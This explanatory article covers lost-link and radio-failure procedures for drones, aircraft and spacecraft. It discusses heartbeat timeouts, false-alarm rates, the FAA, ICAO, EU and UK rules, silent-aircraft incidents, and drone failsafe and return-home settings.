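# Lost-Link Procedures for Aircraft, Drones and Spacecraft, and What They Suggest for AI Agents

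## How does a craft know that it has lost its controllers?

A lost-link procedure is a set of actions that designers or regulators set in advance for an aircraft, drone or spacecraft that has lost contact with its controllers, the people with authority to command it. Depending on the craft, the procedure may be to carry on, circle, return, land, deliberately come down in a chosen place, or switch off most of the equipment and wait. "Controllers" here does not include air traffic controllers, who direct traffic but do not fly the craft.

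Every lost-link procedure starts with a judgement that contact has failed. A pilot in the cockpit makes that judgement, but when nobody is aboard, software has to make it, with little evidence except that messages have stopped arriving.

### The link and its two directions

The link is the radio or data connection between a craft and its controllers. It can run directly from a ground antenna to the craft or pass through a satellite. The uplink carries commands to the craft, and the downlink carries back reports of its position, altitude, speed and condition. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice from the US aviation regulator to its air traffic controllers that expired in April 2017, counted a failure in either direction as "lost link". The definition in the FAA's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2023) also includes any case where the pilot cannot control the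 aircraft, whether or not the link has failed.

When the uplink fails, controllers can often still watch the craft on their screens but cannot change what it does, and the craft falls back on its pre-programmed logic, as CFI Notebook's *Lost Link* explains. When only the downlink fails, commands still get through, but controllers cannot see their effect. For example, they cannot safely order a drone to descend if they do not know its height.

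A craft can detect an uplink failure itself, because messages stop arriving. It learns of a downlink failure only if the ground reports it over the uplink that still works, since the craft's transmitter keeps transmitting whether or not anyone receives the signal. ICAO's *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), which contains the UN aviation agency's standards for the links of remotely piloted aircraft, allows either the system itself or the remote pilot to declare the link lost. A pilot whose display has frozen therefore does not have to wait for the aircraft to detect a failure.

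### What silence does not reveal

Very different causes of silence look the same aboard a drone. If it has received nothing for ten seconds, its receiver may have failed, a hill may be blocking the signal, or someone may be jamming the frequency. The ground station may have lost power or had a software crash, or the controllers may have had nothing to say.

Propagation effects and interference can interrupt the link, according to a paper from the ITU, the UN agency for radio spectrum. *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025), a survey of drone failures, adds unstable links and system faults. Connections also fail on ordinary computer networks. Under Microsoft's *Connection Health Monitoring*, part of a specification for computers that connect to a server, a run of missing messages may mean that the server is down or that the network is broken, and the connected computer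 can only show a warning or try to reconnect.

A craft can lose its link because of a software fault, even when the radio is working. One user of PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, reported such a case in a forum post titled *MAVLink connection freezes with heartbeat timeout and tx_buffer_overruns*. By this account, the sending software on the flight controller (the small computer that steers the drone) froze about eleven minutes into a flight, and a second computer, joined to it by a serial connection, registered a timeout. The connection later came back on its own, but the sequence of commands was badly out of step.

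The software usually cannot tell why a craft has lost its link, though knowing the cause would often make the best response obvious. A drone behind a hill can regain contact by climbing or flying back the way it came. Neither would help a drone with a dead receiver, which could circle until its battery ran out without receiving a signal. If the ground station is merely restarting, the craft should wait a minute. The procedure's author therefore has to pick a response that is tolerable in all these cases.

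### Heartbeats

One cause on that list is easy to remove. If the ground station transmits at regular intervals even when it has no orders to give, silence can no longer mean that the controllers had nothing to say. Engineers use the term "heartbeat" for a short message sent only to show that the sender is still there.

Small drones mostly use the heartbeat in MAVLink, a message format that Lorenz Meier released in 2009 and that the two main open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, have adopted. In *Micro Air Vehicle Link (MAVLink) in a Nutshell*, Koubâa, Allouch and colleagues (2019) call the heartbeat the most important message in the protocol. MAVLink's *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol* requires every component on the network to broadcast a heartbeat, whether or not it is commanding anything, and to monitor the others' heartbeats. On radio links, components usually send one a second.

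A craft treats its link as lost after a set length of silence, called the timeout. MAVLink components on radio links typically time out after four or five missed heartbeats. The protocol doesn't specify the heartbeat rate or how many can be missed, because the right values depend on the channel.

MAVLink messages also carry a counter that runs from 0 to 255 and then starts again. As Koubâa and colleagues explain, a receiver that gets message 41 and then message 44 can tell that two went missing. The counter helps measure how bad a link is, but it can't show that the link is dead, because a gap appears only when a later message arrives. To detect a dead link, the receiver has to time how long it has been since the last message.

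A heartbeat proves that the software sending it is running, but it may prove nothing else. MAVSDK, a programming library for MAVLink applications, keeps sending heartbeats even when the application using it has hung. As MAVSDK's *Heartbeat Watchdog* warns, the other end then cannot distinguish a working application from a stuck one. A drone instructed to return if its ground station failed would fly on in that case.

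MAVSDK's solution is an optional timer that the application must keep resetting. If the resets stop, the heartbeats stop. The resets have to come from code that would halt if the application got stuck, because a separate thread could keep resetting the timer and the heartbeats would continue as before. The timer can also cause false alarms. If a reset comes slightly late, the next heartbeat does not go out, and the gap on the link grows to two seconds or more. Persistent lateness can lead the other end to declare a loss when nothing is wrong. MAVSDK therefore rejects any setting shorter than two seconds.

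### How long to wait

If the timeout is short, a dropout of a few seconds can trigger the lost-link procedure while the link is basically sound, and the drone abandons its work or turns across airspace where nobody expects it. A longer timeout makes this less likely, but a craft that nobody can command then flies on for longer before it responds.

A late signal can cause a false alarm. In another PX4 forum thread, *Incoming MAVLink data handling*, a developer traced dropped connections to a heartbeat, due every second, that arrived a fraction of a second late. The ground-station program disconnected from the vehicle and reconnected when it received the next heartbeat, but by then the earlier packets were lost.

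Suppose the ground station sends one heartbeat a second, each heartbeat independently fails to arrive with probability $p$, and the craft declares the link lost after $k$ missing heartbeats in a row. A false alarm occurs at a given second if one heartbeat arrived, with probability $1-p$, and the next $k$ all failed, with probability $p^k$. The arrival is required so that a long gap counts as one alarm, not a new one every second. The false alarm rate is therefore $(1-p)p^k$ a second, or $3600(1-p)p^k$ an hour.

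Take $p = 0.1$, a poor link, and a drone flying at 15 m/s:

| Missed heartbeats ($k$) | False alarms per hour | Distance flown before reacting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2 | 45 m |
| 4 | 0.32 | 60 m |
| 5 | 0.032 | 75 m |
| 10 | 0.0000003 | 150 m |

Each extra second of waiting adds 15 m of flight and cuts false alarms tenfold. Declaring the link lost after five misses gives one false alarm in about 31 hours of flying, and waiting for ten gives one in about three million hours. On these figures the choice is fairly easy over open fields, where 150 m of flight matters little.

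Heartbeat losses are often not independent, because whatever blocks a radio signal tends to last. A drone that was behind a building a second ago is probably still behind it, and a transmitter that is causing interference does not usually stop after one message. *On the Effect of Temporal Correlation on Joint Success Probability* (2019), a mathematical study of drone networks, found that the success of one transmission is correlated with the success of another, that the correlation fades as the gap between them grows, and that in some settings a sender does better to wait before trying again. The study modeled links from a hovering drone to a user on the ground, not command links, but a heartbeat sent one second after a lost one faces much the same problem.

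Engineers often represent an unreliable link with the Gilbert-Elliott model, in which the link switches between a good state and a bad one, with one probability of going bad and another of recovering. *Enabling On-Demand Cyber-Physical Control Applications with UAV Access Points* (2022) applies the model to a drone that relays data between a device on the ground and a central controller. Each of the two hops has its own good and bad state, and the whole connection is bad whenever either hop is.

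The drone in the example has far more false alarms under this model. Suppose that every heartbeat arrives in the good state and none in the bad one, that the link is bad 10% of the time, as before, and that a bad spell lasts five seconds on average (an invented but plausible figure). A new spell then begins in 2% of all seconds, and the chance that it lasts at least $k$ seconds is $0.8^{k-1}$, so the false-alarm rate is $0.02 \times 0.8^{k-1}$ a second. With $k = 3$ that is about 46 an hour. With $k = 10$ it is still about 10 an hour, some thirty million times the rate in the independent model, though the average loss is identical. Even a timeout of 30 seconds, during which the drone covers 450 m, gives a false alarm about every nine hours. To choose a timeout, a designer needs to know how long outages last where the craft will fly, which can't be worked out from the average loss rate alone.

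Controllers really cannot command the craft during a ten-second outage, so what matters is how long this craft, in this place, can safely go without commands. ICAO frames its standards in the same way. An interruption first puts the aircraft into a "decision state", and if the link does not recover within a set "decision time", the aircraft enters the lost-link state. ICAO gives no figure in seconds for the decision time and requires only that it suit the management and safety needs of the airspace. Once the link counts as lost, a returning signal does not restore normal operation until the remote pilot takes some action. On a link that fails in bursts, that rule should keep an aircraft from switching in and out of its procedure every few seconds.

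These standards apply from 26 November 2026, but the numerical requirements for link quality are still being developed, according to Diotalevi (2026) in *Report of the IFATCA Representative*, an account of ICAO's work written for the international federation of air traffic controllers. He also reports a recommendation to postpone the companion rules on operating such aircraft to November 2030.

Delay is harder to detect than loss. ICAO counts a link as interrupted if it introduces too much delay, even if every message gets through. *Multi-Connectivity for UAVs* (2026) shows why delay matters, using measurements from a drone that combined cellular, satellite and drone-to-drone connections. The connection never dropped, but the software delivered every packet in order, so packets queued behind late ones and then arrived together, too old for real-time use. A craft that only counted arriving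 heartbeats would have judged this link healthy once the delayed packets arrived.

A craft can detect old messages by checking the time of sending included in each one. Signed messages in the current version of MAVLink carry a timestamp, and the receiver discards any that differ from its own clock by more than a minute. This check exists to stop an attacker from replaying old commands. It is a very loose test of freshness, since a drone at 15 m/s covers 900 m in a minute.

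### What happens when the timeout runs out

Once the link counts as lost, the craft starts its fallback, the behaviour that its designers or operators fixed for this situation. The main possibilities are these:

- It can carry on, following the last route that air traffic controllers approved or the mission already in its memory.
- It can loiter, which means holding position or circling at a set place in case the link comes back.
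- It can return to home, flying back to a stored point, usually where it took off.
- It can land, either where it is or at a site that its operators picked beforehand.
- It can end the flight deliberately, for example by stopping its engines, so that it comes down in a chosen place; aviation calls this flight termination.
- A spacecraft can enter safe mode, in which it turns off non-essential equipment, keeps a stable attitude (its orientation in space) and a simple radio set-up, and waits for its controllers to intervene.

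A space probe detects a lost link with a command-loss timer, a long countdown that each command resets. It cannot rely on a heartbeat every second because its controllers may go for long periods without sending anything. Once the link is lost, a craft may go through several fallbacks in turn. The FAA notice, for instance, called for procedures with a route, points at which to orbit, altitudes, and places to end the flight if recovery was not feasible. On many small drones, the owner chooses the fallback in a settings menu.

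Losing contact is a different problem when a pilot is aboard, and the FAA has a separate term for it, "lost communications". 123ATC's *Lost Communications*, a copy of the agency's glossary entry, defines this as the loss of the ability to communicate by radio. The pilot still controls the aircraft but cannot talk to air traffic controllers. The pilot can try another radio, look out of the window, and change the plan if the weather ahead turns bad. A drone follows the fallback that somebody loaded before take-off, and nobody aboard can correct it if it was a poor choice for the day.

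## What must a pilot do when the radio fails?

A pilot whose radio fails can still fly anywhere, and air traffic controllers must keep other aircraft out of the way without being able to ask where the pilot is going. Regulators therefore publish in advance what the pilot should do.

In the United States, the rule for pilots flying under instrument flight rules (IFR) is section 91.185 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 91.185), which the government publishes online in eCFR's *IFR operations*. These pilots navigate by instruments, often in cloud, and air traffic controllers keep them apart. Under visual flight rules (VFR), pilots fly in good weather and look out for other aircraft themselves.

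An IFR pilot needs a clearance, which is permission from air traffic controllers to fly a given route at a given altitude up to a point called the clearance limit. The pilot needs further permission to fly beyond that point.

### The American rule, clause by clause

The first clause lets air traffic controllers authorize something different. After that, everything depends on the weather.

If the radio fails in visual conditions, or the aircraft later comes out of cloud into clear air, the pilot must continue visually and land "as soon as practicable". In a note in *Two-way Radio Communications Failure* (2015), an earlier edition of its manual for pilots, the FAA explains that the aim is to get the aircraft out of the IFR system, where air traffic controllers may have to delay or reroute others to protect it. The FAA also warns against reading the phrase as "as soon as possible". A pilot may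 pass over an airport that is unsuitable for the aircraft, and need not land a few minutes short of the destination.

In instrument conditions the pilot has to continue, and the rule settles the route, the altitude and the time to start down.

**Route.** The pilot normally flies the route in the last clearance received. If air traffic controllers were directing the aircraft off its route with compass headings, known as radar vectors, the pilot flies straight from where the radio failed to the fix (a named point on the chart), route or airway that the vectors were leading to. A pilot with no assigned route flies the one controllers said to expect or, if they mentioned none, the one in the filed flight plan.

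**Altitude.** A route consists of segments, each with its own minimum altitude for instrument flight, which rises over high ground. On each segment the pilot flies the highest of three altitudes:

- the one in the last clearance
- the minimum for that segment
- the one that air traffic controllers have said to expect later

Because the pilot flies the highest of the three altitudes and one of them is the minimum, the chosen altitude can never be too low for the terrain. According to the FAA's 2015 note, an expected altitude counts only from the time or place that controllers attached to it. If the radio fails after that point and the clearance to climb never came, the expected altitude no longer applies. A pilot told to expect a lower altitude stays at the higher one until it is time to leave the clearance limit.

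**Leaving the clearance limit.** If an approach (a published path down to a runway) begins at the clearance limit, the pilot starts down as close as possible to the "expect further clearance" time, which air traffic controllers give to an aircraft they have told to wait. If the pilot has no such time, they start down as close as possible to the estimated time of arrival, calculated from the flight time in the flight plan. If no approach begins at the limit, the pilot leaves it at the "expect further clearance" time, or on reaching it if there is none. The pilot then flies to a fix where an approach does begin and starts down as close as possible to the estimated time of arrival.

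### One flight under the rule

Suppose a pilot is flying in cloud when the radio fails at 12:03. At 12:00, air traffic controllers assigned the flight 5,000 ft and told the pilot to expect 10,000 ft in ten minutes. The minimum altitude is 4,000 ft on the current segment of the route and 7,000 ft on the next, which the aircraft will reach at 12:06.

The pilot stays at 5,000 ft until 12:06, because the expected 10,000 ft does not apply until 12:10. At the start of the next segment, its 7,000 ft minimum becomes the highest altitude in force, so the pilot climbs to 7,000 ft, starting earlier if the chart sets a minimum height for crossing that point. At 12:10 the pilot climbs to 10,000 ft. If a later segment had a minimum of 11,000 ft, the pilot would climb to 11,000 ft for that segment and then return to 10,000 ft.

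Air traffic controllers can work all of this out without radio contact. They keep 5,000 ft free along the first segment and the airspace up to 7,000 ft free around the point where the second begins. From 12:10 they move other aircraft near the route at 8,000 or 9,000 ft, since the aircraft without a radio will climb through both altitudes.

Controllers may not know exactly when the radio failed. A controller who calls at 12:11 and gets no reply can't tell whether the radio failed at 12:09, in which case the pilot is now climbing to 10,000 ft, or at 12:10:30, in which case the pilot is staying at 7,000 ft. Until radar shows which, the controller must protect both altitudes.

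The pilot uses the same method for the arrival. If the estimated time of arrival is 13:10 and at 13:02 the aircraft reaches the fix where its approach begins, the pilot circles there for eight minutes before descending, because air traffic controllers expect the aircraft to descend at 13:10.

### Why both sides need the same script

The current edition of the FAA's manual, *Two-way Radio Communications Failure*, tells pilots that air traffic controllers will assume a silent aircraft is following 14 CFR 91.185. *Communication Failure Policy Review* (2025), a paper for the air traffic controllers' federation, IFATCA, explains the reasoning most clearly: the more predictable the silent aircraft, the easier it is to keep others away from it. The best fallback for the pilot alone might be quite different. A pilot who took the shortest way to a good runway would probably land sooner, but controllers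 would have to keep every other aircraft in the area well clear until then.

Without radar, the FAA's *Control Actions*, part of its instructions to air traffic controllers, requires them to restrict or suspend any IFR traffic that an overdue or unreported aircraft could affect. The restriction lasts until 30 minutes after a time that depends on the flight, such as its expected arrival over the radio beacon serving the destination. For the next 30 minutes, normal traffic can resume only if the pilots or operators of the other aircraft agree. At airports without a tower, the runway lights must be on at least 30 minutes before the expected arrival and stay on until the aircraft is found or until 30 minutes after its fuel should have run out.

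The visual option makes a silent aircraft harder to predict. A pilot who weaves between clouds to stay in clear air has no fixed path, and IFATCA warns that air traffic controllers may keep steering other aircraft around the route in the flight plan. Their instructions could then bring aircraft closer together. Fast jets also often cannot stay clear of cloud. Britain says it expects IFR flights on established routes to follow the instrument procedure even in clear weather. This keeps the path predictable, but a silent aircraft that could have landed early stays in the air longer.

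### Where the script runs out

The FAA's manual says it is "virtually impossible" to write procedures for every situation. Pilots should use good judgement in cases the rule does not cover. Another regulation, 14 CFR 91.3(b), also lets them depart from the flight rules as far as an emergency requires. The pilot decides whether a radio failure is itself an emergency. A pilot whose engine is also failing, for example, should not circle for eight minutes to match an estimated arrival time.

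Air traffic controllers can't tell that a pilot has used this freedom until the aircraft visibly leaves its expected path, so it makes sense that the manual allows it only in emergencies and in cases the rules don't cover.

The American rule also has no timeout. A pilot complained in a report to ASRS, NASA's collection of safety reports by aviation staff, that the manual gives little help on how long to wait before treating the radio as lost (*ATC Communication Failure Procedures*, 2025). Pilots often hear nothing for a while because a controller is handing over to another or working several frequencies at once. An aircraft flying at 250 knots covers about 21 nautical miles (39 km) in five minutes. The pilot asked the FAA for an agreed figure, particularly around New York.

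The worry about New York came from an outage in April 2025, when radar and radio went down at the facility handling traffic for Newark. Chip Wright, an airline pilot bound for Newark that day, describes in *The problem with lost com procedures*, an article for the US pilots' association AOPA, how his company told him to divert to Indianapolis, then to carry on, then to divert after all. He argues that the guidance assumes a single aircraft with broken equipment and hardly considers a ground station losing contact with dozens of aircraft at once.

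I think this objection is strong. The script keeps a silent aircraft safe because controllers can move other aircraft out of its way. When a whole area loses radio contact, controllers can't do that, and several aircraft may have the same estimated arrival time at the same fix. Controllers also rarely leave a flight on its filed route all the way to the runway, so many of those pilots would be on vectors or shortcuts when contact was lost. Wright wrote that the FAA was working with airlines and pilots' unions on a procedure for this case.

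### Signals that need no voice

A pilot whose radio fails may still be able to signal controllers with the transponder, a device that answers radar with a four-digit code. Most aircraft in busy airspace carry one. Setting it to 7600 shows that the flight has lost radio contact. The code does nothing outside radar coverage, as the FAA reminds pilots. Drones that lose their link use a different code, 7400.

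Pilots should meanwhile keep trying to make contact. The manual suggests trying the previous frequency, the emergency frequency 121.5 MHz, flight service stations and long-range radio services, at the same time if possible. Pilots should also listen to radio navigation beacons, some of which can carry speech. The European rule adds satellite phones, mobile phones, text messages over a data link, and relays through other aircraft.

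Often only the pilot's transmitter has failed and the receiver still works, much as a spacecraft can lose its downlink but still receive commands. Air traffic controllers can then ask the pilot to respond without speaking. Under the FAA's instructions, they may ask the pilot to make a turn, change the transponder code, or switch the transponder to standby long enough to show that the loss of its signal on radar is deliberate. If the pilot complies, controllers can keep issuing clearances.

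Near an airport, the tower can shine a colored light at the aircraft. The meanings are fixed by regulation, set out in eCFR's *ATC light signals*, and the FAA's *ATCT Light Gun Signals* (2026) gives them on a single sheet:

| Light | Aircraft in flight | Aircraft on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Steady green | Cleared to land | Cleared for take-off |
| Flashing green | Return for landing, then wait for steady green | Cleared to taxi |
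| Steady red | Give way and keep circling | Stop |
| Flashing red | Airport unsafe, do not land | Taxi clear of the runway in use |
| Flashing white | No meaning | Return to starting point on the airport |
| Alternating red and green | Use extreme caution | Use extreme caution |

A pilot whose radio has failed can acknowledge signals but not reply. For example, a helicopter pilot in flight acknowledges by flashing the landing light or, by day, rocking the rotor, according to the FAA's *Visual Signals*.

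### The international and European versions

ICAO has had a radio-failure rule since 1948. As IFATCA quotes it, the original allowed a pilot to stay in visual weather, to land as soon as practicable, or to follow the flight plan strictly at the higher of the last acknowledged altitude and the minimum safe altitude. Descent began at the expected approach time or, if there was none, at the arrival time in the flight plan.

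The current version keeps that outline and adds detail. Where air traffic controllers do not use radar, a pilot in cloud holds the last assigned speed and level, or the minimum altitude if that is higher, for 20 minutes after missing a compulsory position report. The pilot then changes to the speed and level in the filed flight plan. The pilot should land, if possible, within 30 minutes of the estimated arrival time or the last expected approach time, whichever is later.

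*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/404* (2024) rewrote the European Union's procedure and has applied since 1 May 2025. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, had proposed the change in anticipation of an ICAO amendment. The 20-minute wait now applies under radar too, starting when the pilot sets the transponder to 7600. OPSGROUP, a membership group for flight operators, explains that the wait used to be seven minutes and that the longer one gives air traffic controllers more time to find the aircraft and protect its track. Pilots and controllers seldom notice a failure at the same moment. In a large sector, many minutes can pass before a controller has a reason to call, so IFATCA wants every procedure to begin with a minimum period on the existing clearance.

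The other main change is a new code, 7601. An IFR pilot in Europe who has lost the radio, is in clear weather and decides to land visually at the nearest suitable airport sets 7601 instead of 7600. Controllers can then see that the aircraft is leaving its route, which partly answers the objection to the visual option. Regulators have also discussed codes up to 7604 for other maneuvers, but ordinary flights already use those numbers, and neither cockpit nor ground equipment treats them as emergency codes.

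Britain kept its old procedure. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Radio Communication Failure Procedures* (2025) warns that foreign crews may follow the EU rules over Britain by mistake. Under the British procedure, pilots wait seven minutes, not 20. If a crew sets 7601 in British airspace, the aircraft's label on the controller's screen will not flash. Switzerland also declined to adopt the new code at first.

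The same flight therefore ends up at different heights in different places. Suppose the pilot in the earlier example sets 7600 at 12:04 and that the filed flight plan gives a cruising level of 12,000 ft. Ignoring climb times and any special procedure on a departure or arrival chart, the three rules give these altitudes:

| Time | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
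| 12:04 | 5,000 ft | 5,000 ft | 5,000 ft |
| 12:06 | 7,000 ft | 7,000 ft | 7,000 ft |
| 12:10 | 10,000 ft | 7,000 ft | 7,000 ft |
| 12:11 | 10,000 ft | 7,000 ft | 12,000 ft |
| 12:24 | 10,000 ft | 12,000 ft | 12,000 ft |

Any of the three would work if the crew and the controller both knew which was in force. But a crew may remember the wrong one, and IFATCA notes that crews may overlook local variations when the cockpit is busy.

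According to IFATCA, ICAO is considering a change in its next revision that would let pilots return to the departure airport if the radio fails soon after take-off, or divert to an alternate airport named in the flight plan. Both options would help pilots on long flights, who may now have to cross borders or fly towards a conflict zone without radio contact. But air traffic controllers would have to protect several possible paths until they learned which one the pilot had taken. The British regulator expected the new rules to take effect from November 2028.

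### What silence looks like from the ground

Air traffic controllers know from the radio-failure rule where the aircraft should go, but not why it is silent. In the United States, FAA instructions require them to treat the flight as suspicious and report it if they have not restored contact after five minutes, even though the pilot may be following the rule perfectly.

On 4 June 2023 a Cessna Citation business jet left Elizabethton, Tennessee, for Long Island with a pilot and three passengers. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes what happened next. At 13:25 the pilot acknowledged a clearance to 34,000 ft. Three minutes later an air traffic controller told him to stop climbing at 33,000 ft because of crossing traffic. The pilot did not answer, and the jet climbed to 34,000 ft and levelled off.

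For the next hour it followed the waypoints in its flight plan at its last acknowledged altitude, as a pilot flying in cloud with a dead radio would have done. The jet first clearly departed from that procedure at 14:32, when it passed over its destination without descending and headed southwest. Air Force fighters reached it at about 15:20. Their pilots saw one person slumped across the front seats and no movement in the cabin, and got no reaction to radio calls, maneuvers or flares. Two minutes later the jet spiralled into the mountains of Virginia, killing all four people aboard.

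The NTSB concluded that everyone had probably passed out from lack of oxygen after the cabin lost pressure, and that the autopilot had flown the route. The fact that the plane followed its flight plan did not show that anyone was awake. In September 2022, a Cessna 551 had flown on in much the same way from Spain across Europe to the Baltic Sea, where it crashed near the Latvian coast. According to LSM, Latvia's public broadcaster, the official report also found that a loss of cabin pressure had incapacitated the people aboard.

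Most airliners that go silent do so for ordinary reasons, but air forces still have to investigate. In June 2026 Hungary sent two fighters to an Arkia Airbus flying from Tel Aviv to Prague, as reported in Ynetnews' *Hungarian fighter jets escort Israeli passenger plane after NATO alert*. The fighter pilots soon made contact with the crew, normal radio communication resumed, and the fighters escorted the airliner out of Hungarian airspace. Arkia said the crew had kept to the approved flight plan throughout.

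On 4 July Hungary also sent fighters to a Cathay Pacific flight from Hong Kong to London that had lost radio contact. According to OKDIARIO's *A Cathay Pacific A350 flying Hong Kong to London went silent* (2026), the fighters took off nine minutes after the alert, and the crew restored contact after a visual signal near the border. The airline said this aircraft, too, had stayed on its authorized route.

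IFATCA reports a complaint from the pilots' federation IFALPA that some countries have tried to recover the cost of such flights from airlines and even from pilots. IFALPA fears that crews facing a fine will be slower to admit that they have lost contact. A crew that delays setting 7600 gives controllers less time to clear its path and more reason to call the air force.

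## What does a small drone do when its link drops?

When a small drone loses its link, it follows a fallback that the maker sets by default and the owner can usually change in a settings menu, where it is called the "failsafe". A pilot whose radio fails instead follows a regulator's rule that applies to everyone.

Many small drones have two links, and either can fail while the other still works. One carries the pilot's stick movements from a hand-held remote control. The other, the data link, connects the drone to a ground station, usually a laptop or tablet running a map and mission program. A pilot steering by hand needs the first link constantly, but a drone flying a stored mission can continue for minutes without either.

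### How long the drone waits

When the remote control's signal fails, a drone running PX4 keeps following the last stick position it received until a timeout expires, so it continues forward if the pilot was pushing forward. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* therefore recommends a short timeout for this link, and COEX's *Failsafe configuration*, from a drone kit's manual, suggests half a second.

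Timeouts on the data link are longer. ArduPilot's software for multicopters (drones with several rotors) waits five seconds after the last heartbeat by default, according to its *GCS Failsafe*. PX4's *Parameter Reference* gives ten seconds, and DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger* gives 60 seconds for that company's drones.

| Source of the setting | Link | Timeout | Distance flown at 15 m/s |
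|---|---|---|---|
| COEX (recommended) | Remote control | 0.5 s | 7.5 m |
| ArduPilot (default) | Data link | 5 s | 75 m |
| PX4 (default) | Data link | 10 s | 150 m |
| DeltaQuad (default) | Data link | 60 s | 900 m |

After the timeout, PX4 normally holds position for another five seconds before doing anything else, so that the pilot can notice and choose a different flight mode. Owners can set this pause from zero to 25 seconds. A longer pause suits long-range flights, where brief dropouts are common and each would otherwise send the drone home.

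The ArduPilot timer starts only if a ground station has connected at some point. After that, a pilot who switches off the laptop in flight triggers the fallback. When ArduPilot's developers were discussing the feature, Mackay (2014), in *Copter GCS failsafe*, worried that such false alarms would make drones turn for home or land without warning. The current software still reacts this way, but owners can set it to ignore a lost ground station while the pilot is flying by hand.

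### The choices on offer

PX4 ranks its responses from least to most severe: do nothing, warn, hold position, return, land, stop the motors, terminate the flight. If two faults call for different responses, the drone takes the more severe one. For example, if the owner has chosen return for a lost remote control link and landing for a lost data link, a drone that loses both will land. The ranking is fixed, so landing outranks returning even when the drone is over a lake.

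ArduPilot offers similar options for multicopters. The drone can return home, retrace its outbound path, land on the spot, brake to a stop, or fly a landing sequence stored in its mission. If satellite positioning is unusable, a drone set to return will land instead. If the owner enters an invalid value, such as 99, the drone returns home. Separate settings let the drone finish its mission or complete a landing it has already begun.

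Makers of ready-made drones may give owners less control over this response. Skydio's *Supported MAVLink Parameters* lists return as the default when the data link fails and marks the setting read-only. For DJI drones, the best evidence here comes from users. *A Review of the Operational Use of UAS in Public Safety Emergency Incidents* (Ray, Singer and Ahmed, 2022) covers 114 call-outs on which a rescue team in Boulder, Colorado, flew drones between 2016 and 2021. It describes return to home as the only contingency mode on DJI hardware. A failed connection or a critically low battery triggered it, and pilots could also request it. They often did so when nothing was wrong, because it was a convenient way to bring the drone back.

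Letting a mission continue can be safer than interrupting it. *Telemetry Loss While Flying in Autonomous Mode*, a post on the PX4 forum, attributes a crash to the fallback itself. A home-built 7.5 kg fixed-wing drone was flying a mission when its data link dropped, and it switched to hold, as its owner had instructed. By the owner's account, the autopilot cut the throttle to zero, and the heavy aircraft lost speed in the turn and stalled. The owner planned to disable the fallback so that later missions would continue. This is one owner's diagnosis, with no investigation behind it, but a fallback can put a drone through a maneuver that its owner has never tested, at a moment when nobody may be able to correct it.

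### If the link comes back

An ArduPilot multicopter that has started its fallback stays in it after the heartbeats resume. To take over, the pilot has to move the flight-mode switch to another position and back, or send a command from the reconnected ground station. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* describes two stages for fixed-wing drones. The drone resumes what it was doing after a short loss, but after a long one it returns to its launch point by default and keeps returning even if the signal recovers.

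PX4's five-second hold also gives the remote control a chance to reconnect before the drone starts flying home. The manual for PX4's development version gives the full rule for a different fault, a disagreement between two satellite receivers. If that fault clears during the hold, the drone resumes its mission, but it continues any return or landing it has already begun.

Like ICAO's rule on returning signals, staying in the fallback after the link returns stops a drone on a bad link from switching back and forth. But it also means one long dropout ends the flight unless the pilot steps in.

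### Return to home, step by step

The usual sequence has four steps:

1. Around take-off, the drone stores its satellite position as the home point.
2. When the fallback starts, the drone climbs to a return height that the owner set before the flight, unless it is already higher.
3. It flies straight to the home point.
4. Above the home point it descends, lands and stops its motors.

Each step relies on information from earlier, which may be outdated or incomplete. The home point may be recorded correctly and still be useless, for example if the pilot took off from a boat that has since moved. The return height accounts only for obstacles the owner thought of. If the owner sets 50 m and there is an 80 m tower on the straight line home, the drone will fly into it unless it can detect and avoid obstacles.

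Hills cause the same problem, because the drone normally measures its return height from the take-off point. Ray and colleagues call the return height setting a critical item on the pre-flight checklist, and they want future drones to avoid obstacles and follow the terrain on the way back. During a 2020 search for a missing hiker, the Boulder team's drone climbed about 500 m above its launch point before a software limit stopped it, still 130 m below the summit.

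Owners can also store rally points, which are places other than home where the drone can wait or land. A fixed-wing drone cannot land vertically, so its owner usually has to define a landing approach.

### When the battery cannot cover the trip

Suppose a drone is 3 km from home and flies at 15 m/s through the air. In still air, it needs 200 seconds to get back. Against a 10 m/s wind, it covers the ground at 5 m/s and needs 600 seconds. If the battery has 480 seconds left, the drone travels 2,400 m and comes down 600 m short of home.

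The pilot may have seen no sign of trouble on the way out. If the drone took off with ten minutes of battery and the wind behind it, it flew at 25 m/s over the ground and reached the 3 km point in two minutes. The battery still shows 80%, but the drone cannot get home against the wind.

In general, the time needed is $d/(v-w)$, where $d$ is the distance, $v$ the speed through the air and $w$ the headwind. With 480 seconds of battery, ignoring the climb and descent, the results are these:

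| Headwind | Speed over the ground | Time to get home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 15 m/s | 200 s | Arrives with 280 s left |
| 5 m/s | 10 m/s | 300 s | Arrives with 180 s left |
| 8 m/s | 7 m/s | 429 s | Arrives with 51 s left |
| 10 m/s | 5 m/s | 600 s | 600 m short |
| 12 m/s | 3 m/s | 1,000 s | 1,560 m short |
| 15 m/s | 0 m/s | Never | Makes no progress |

The drone can get home only if the headwind is below 8.75 m/s. Near that limit, waiting for the link is dangerous. In an 8 m/s wind, a drone that turns back at once arrives with 51 seconds to spare, but one that first circles for a minute runs out of power 60 m from home. Climbing to the return height also uses energy, and the wind is usually stronger higher up.

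Battery alarms based on percentages can come too late to help. By default, PX4 treats 7% as critical, when drones commonly turn for home, and 5% as an emergency, when they commonly land. In the example, 7% is enough for 42 seconds of flight, or 210 m against the wind. A drone already returning because of a lost link would reach 5% after flying 2,250 m and start to land 750 m from home, with 30 seconds of power left.

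A better alarm compares the flight time remaining with the time needed to return. In the example, this would turn the drone round 2.5 km out, 100 seconds after take-off, provided the software knew the wind. PX4 release 1.17 has such a check, on by default. But the manual for PX4's development version says the check never triggers, and gives no warning, if the software has no estimate of the remaining flight time. This happens with common types of battery sensor if the owner has not entered the battery's capacity, which is blank by default.

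A drone that can't reach home will land wherever along the route its battery runs out, with no power left to hover while it looks for a clear spot or to climb away from a bad one. If it lands as soon as it loses the link, it has eight minutes for a slow descent, and the owner can search near its last reported position. So landing at once is better when the return would fail and the ground below is clear.

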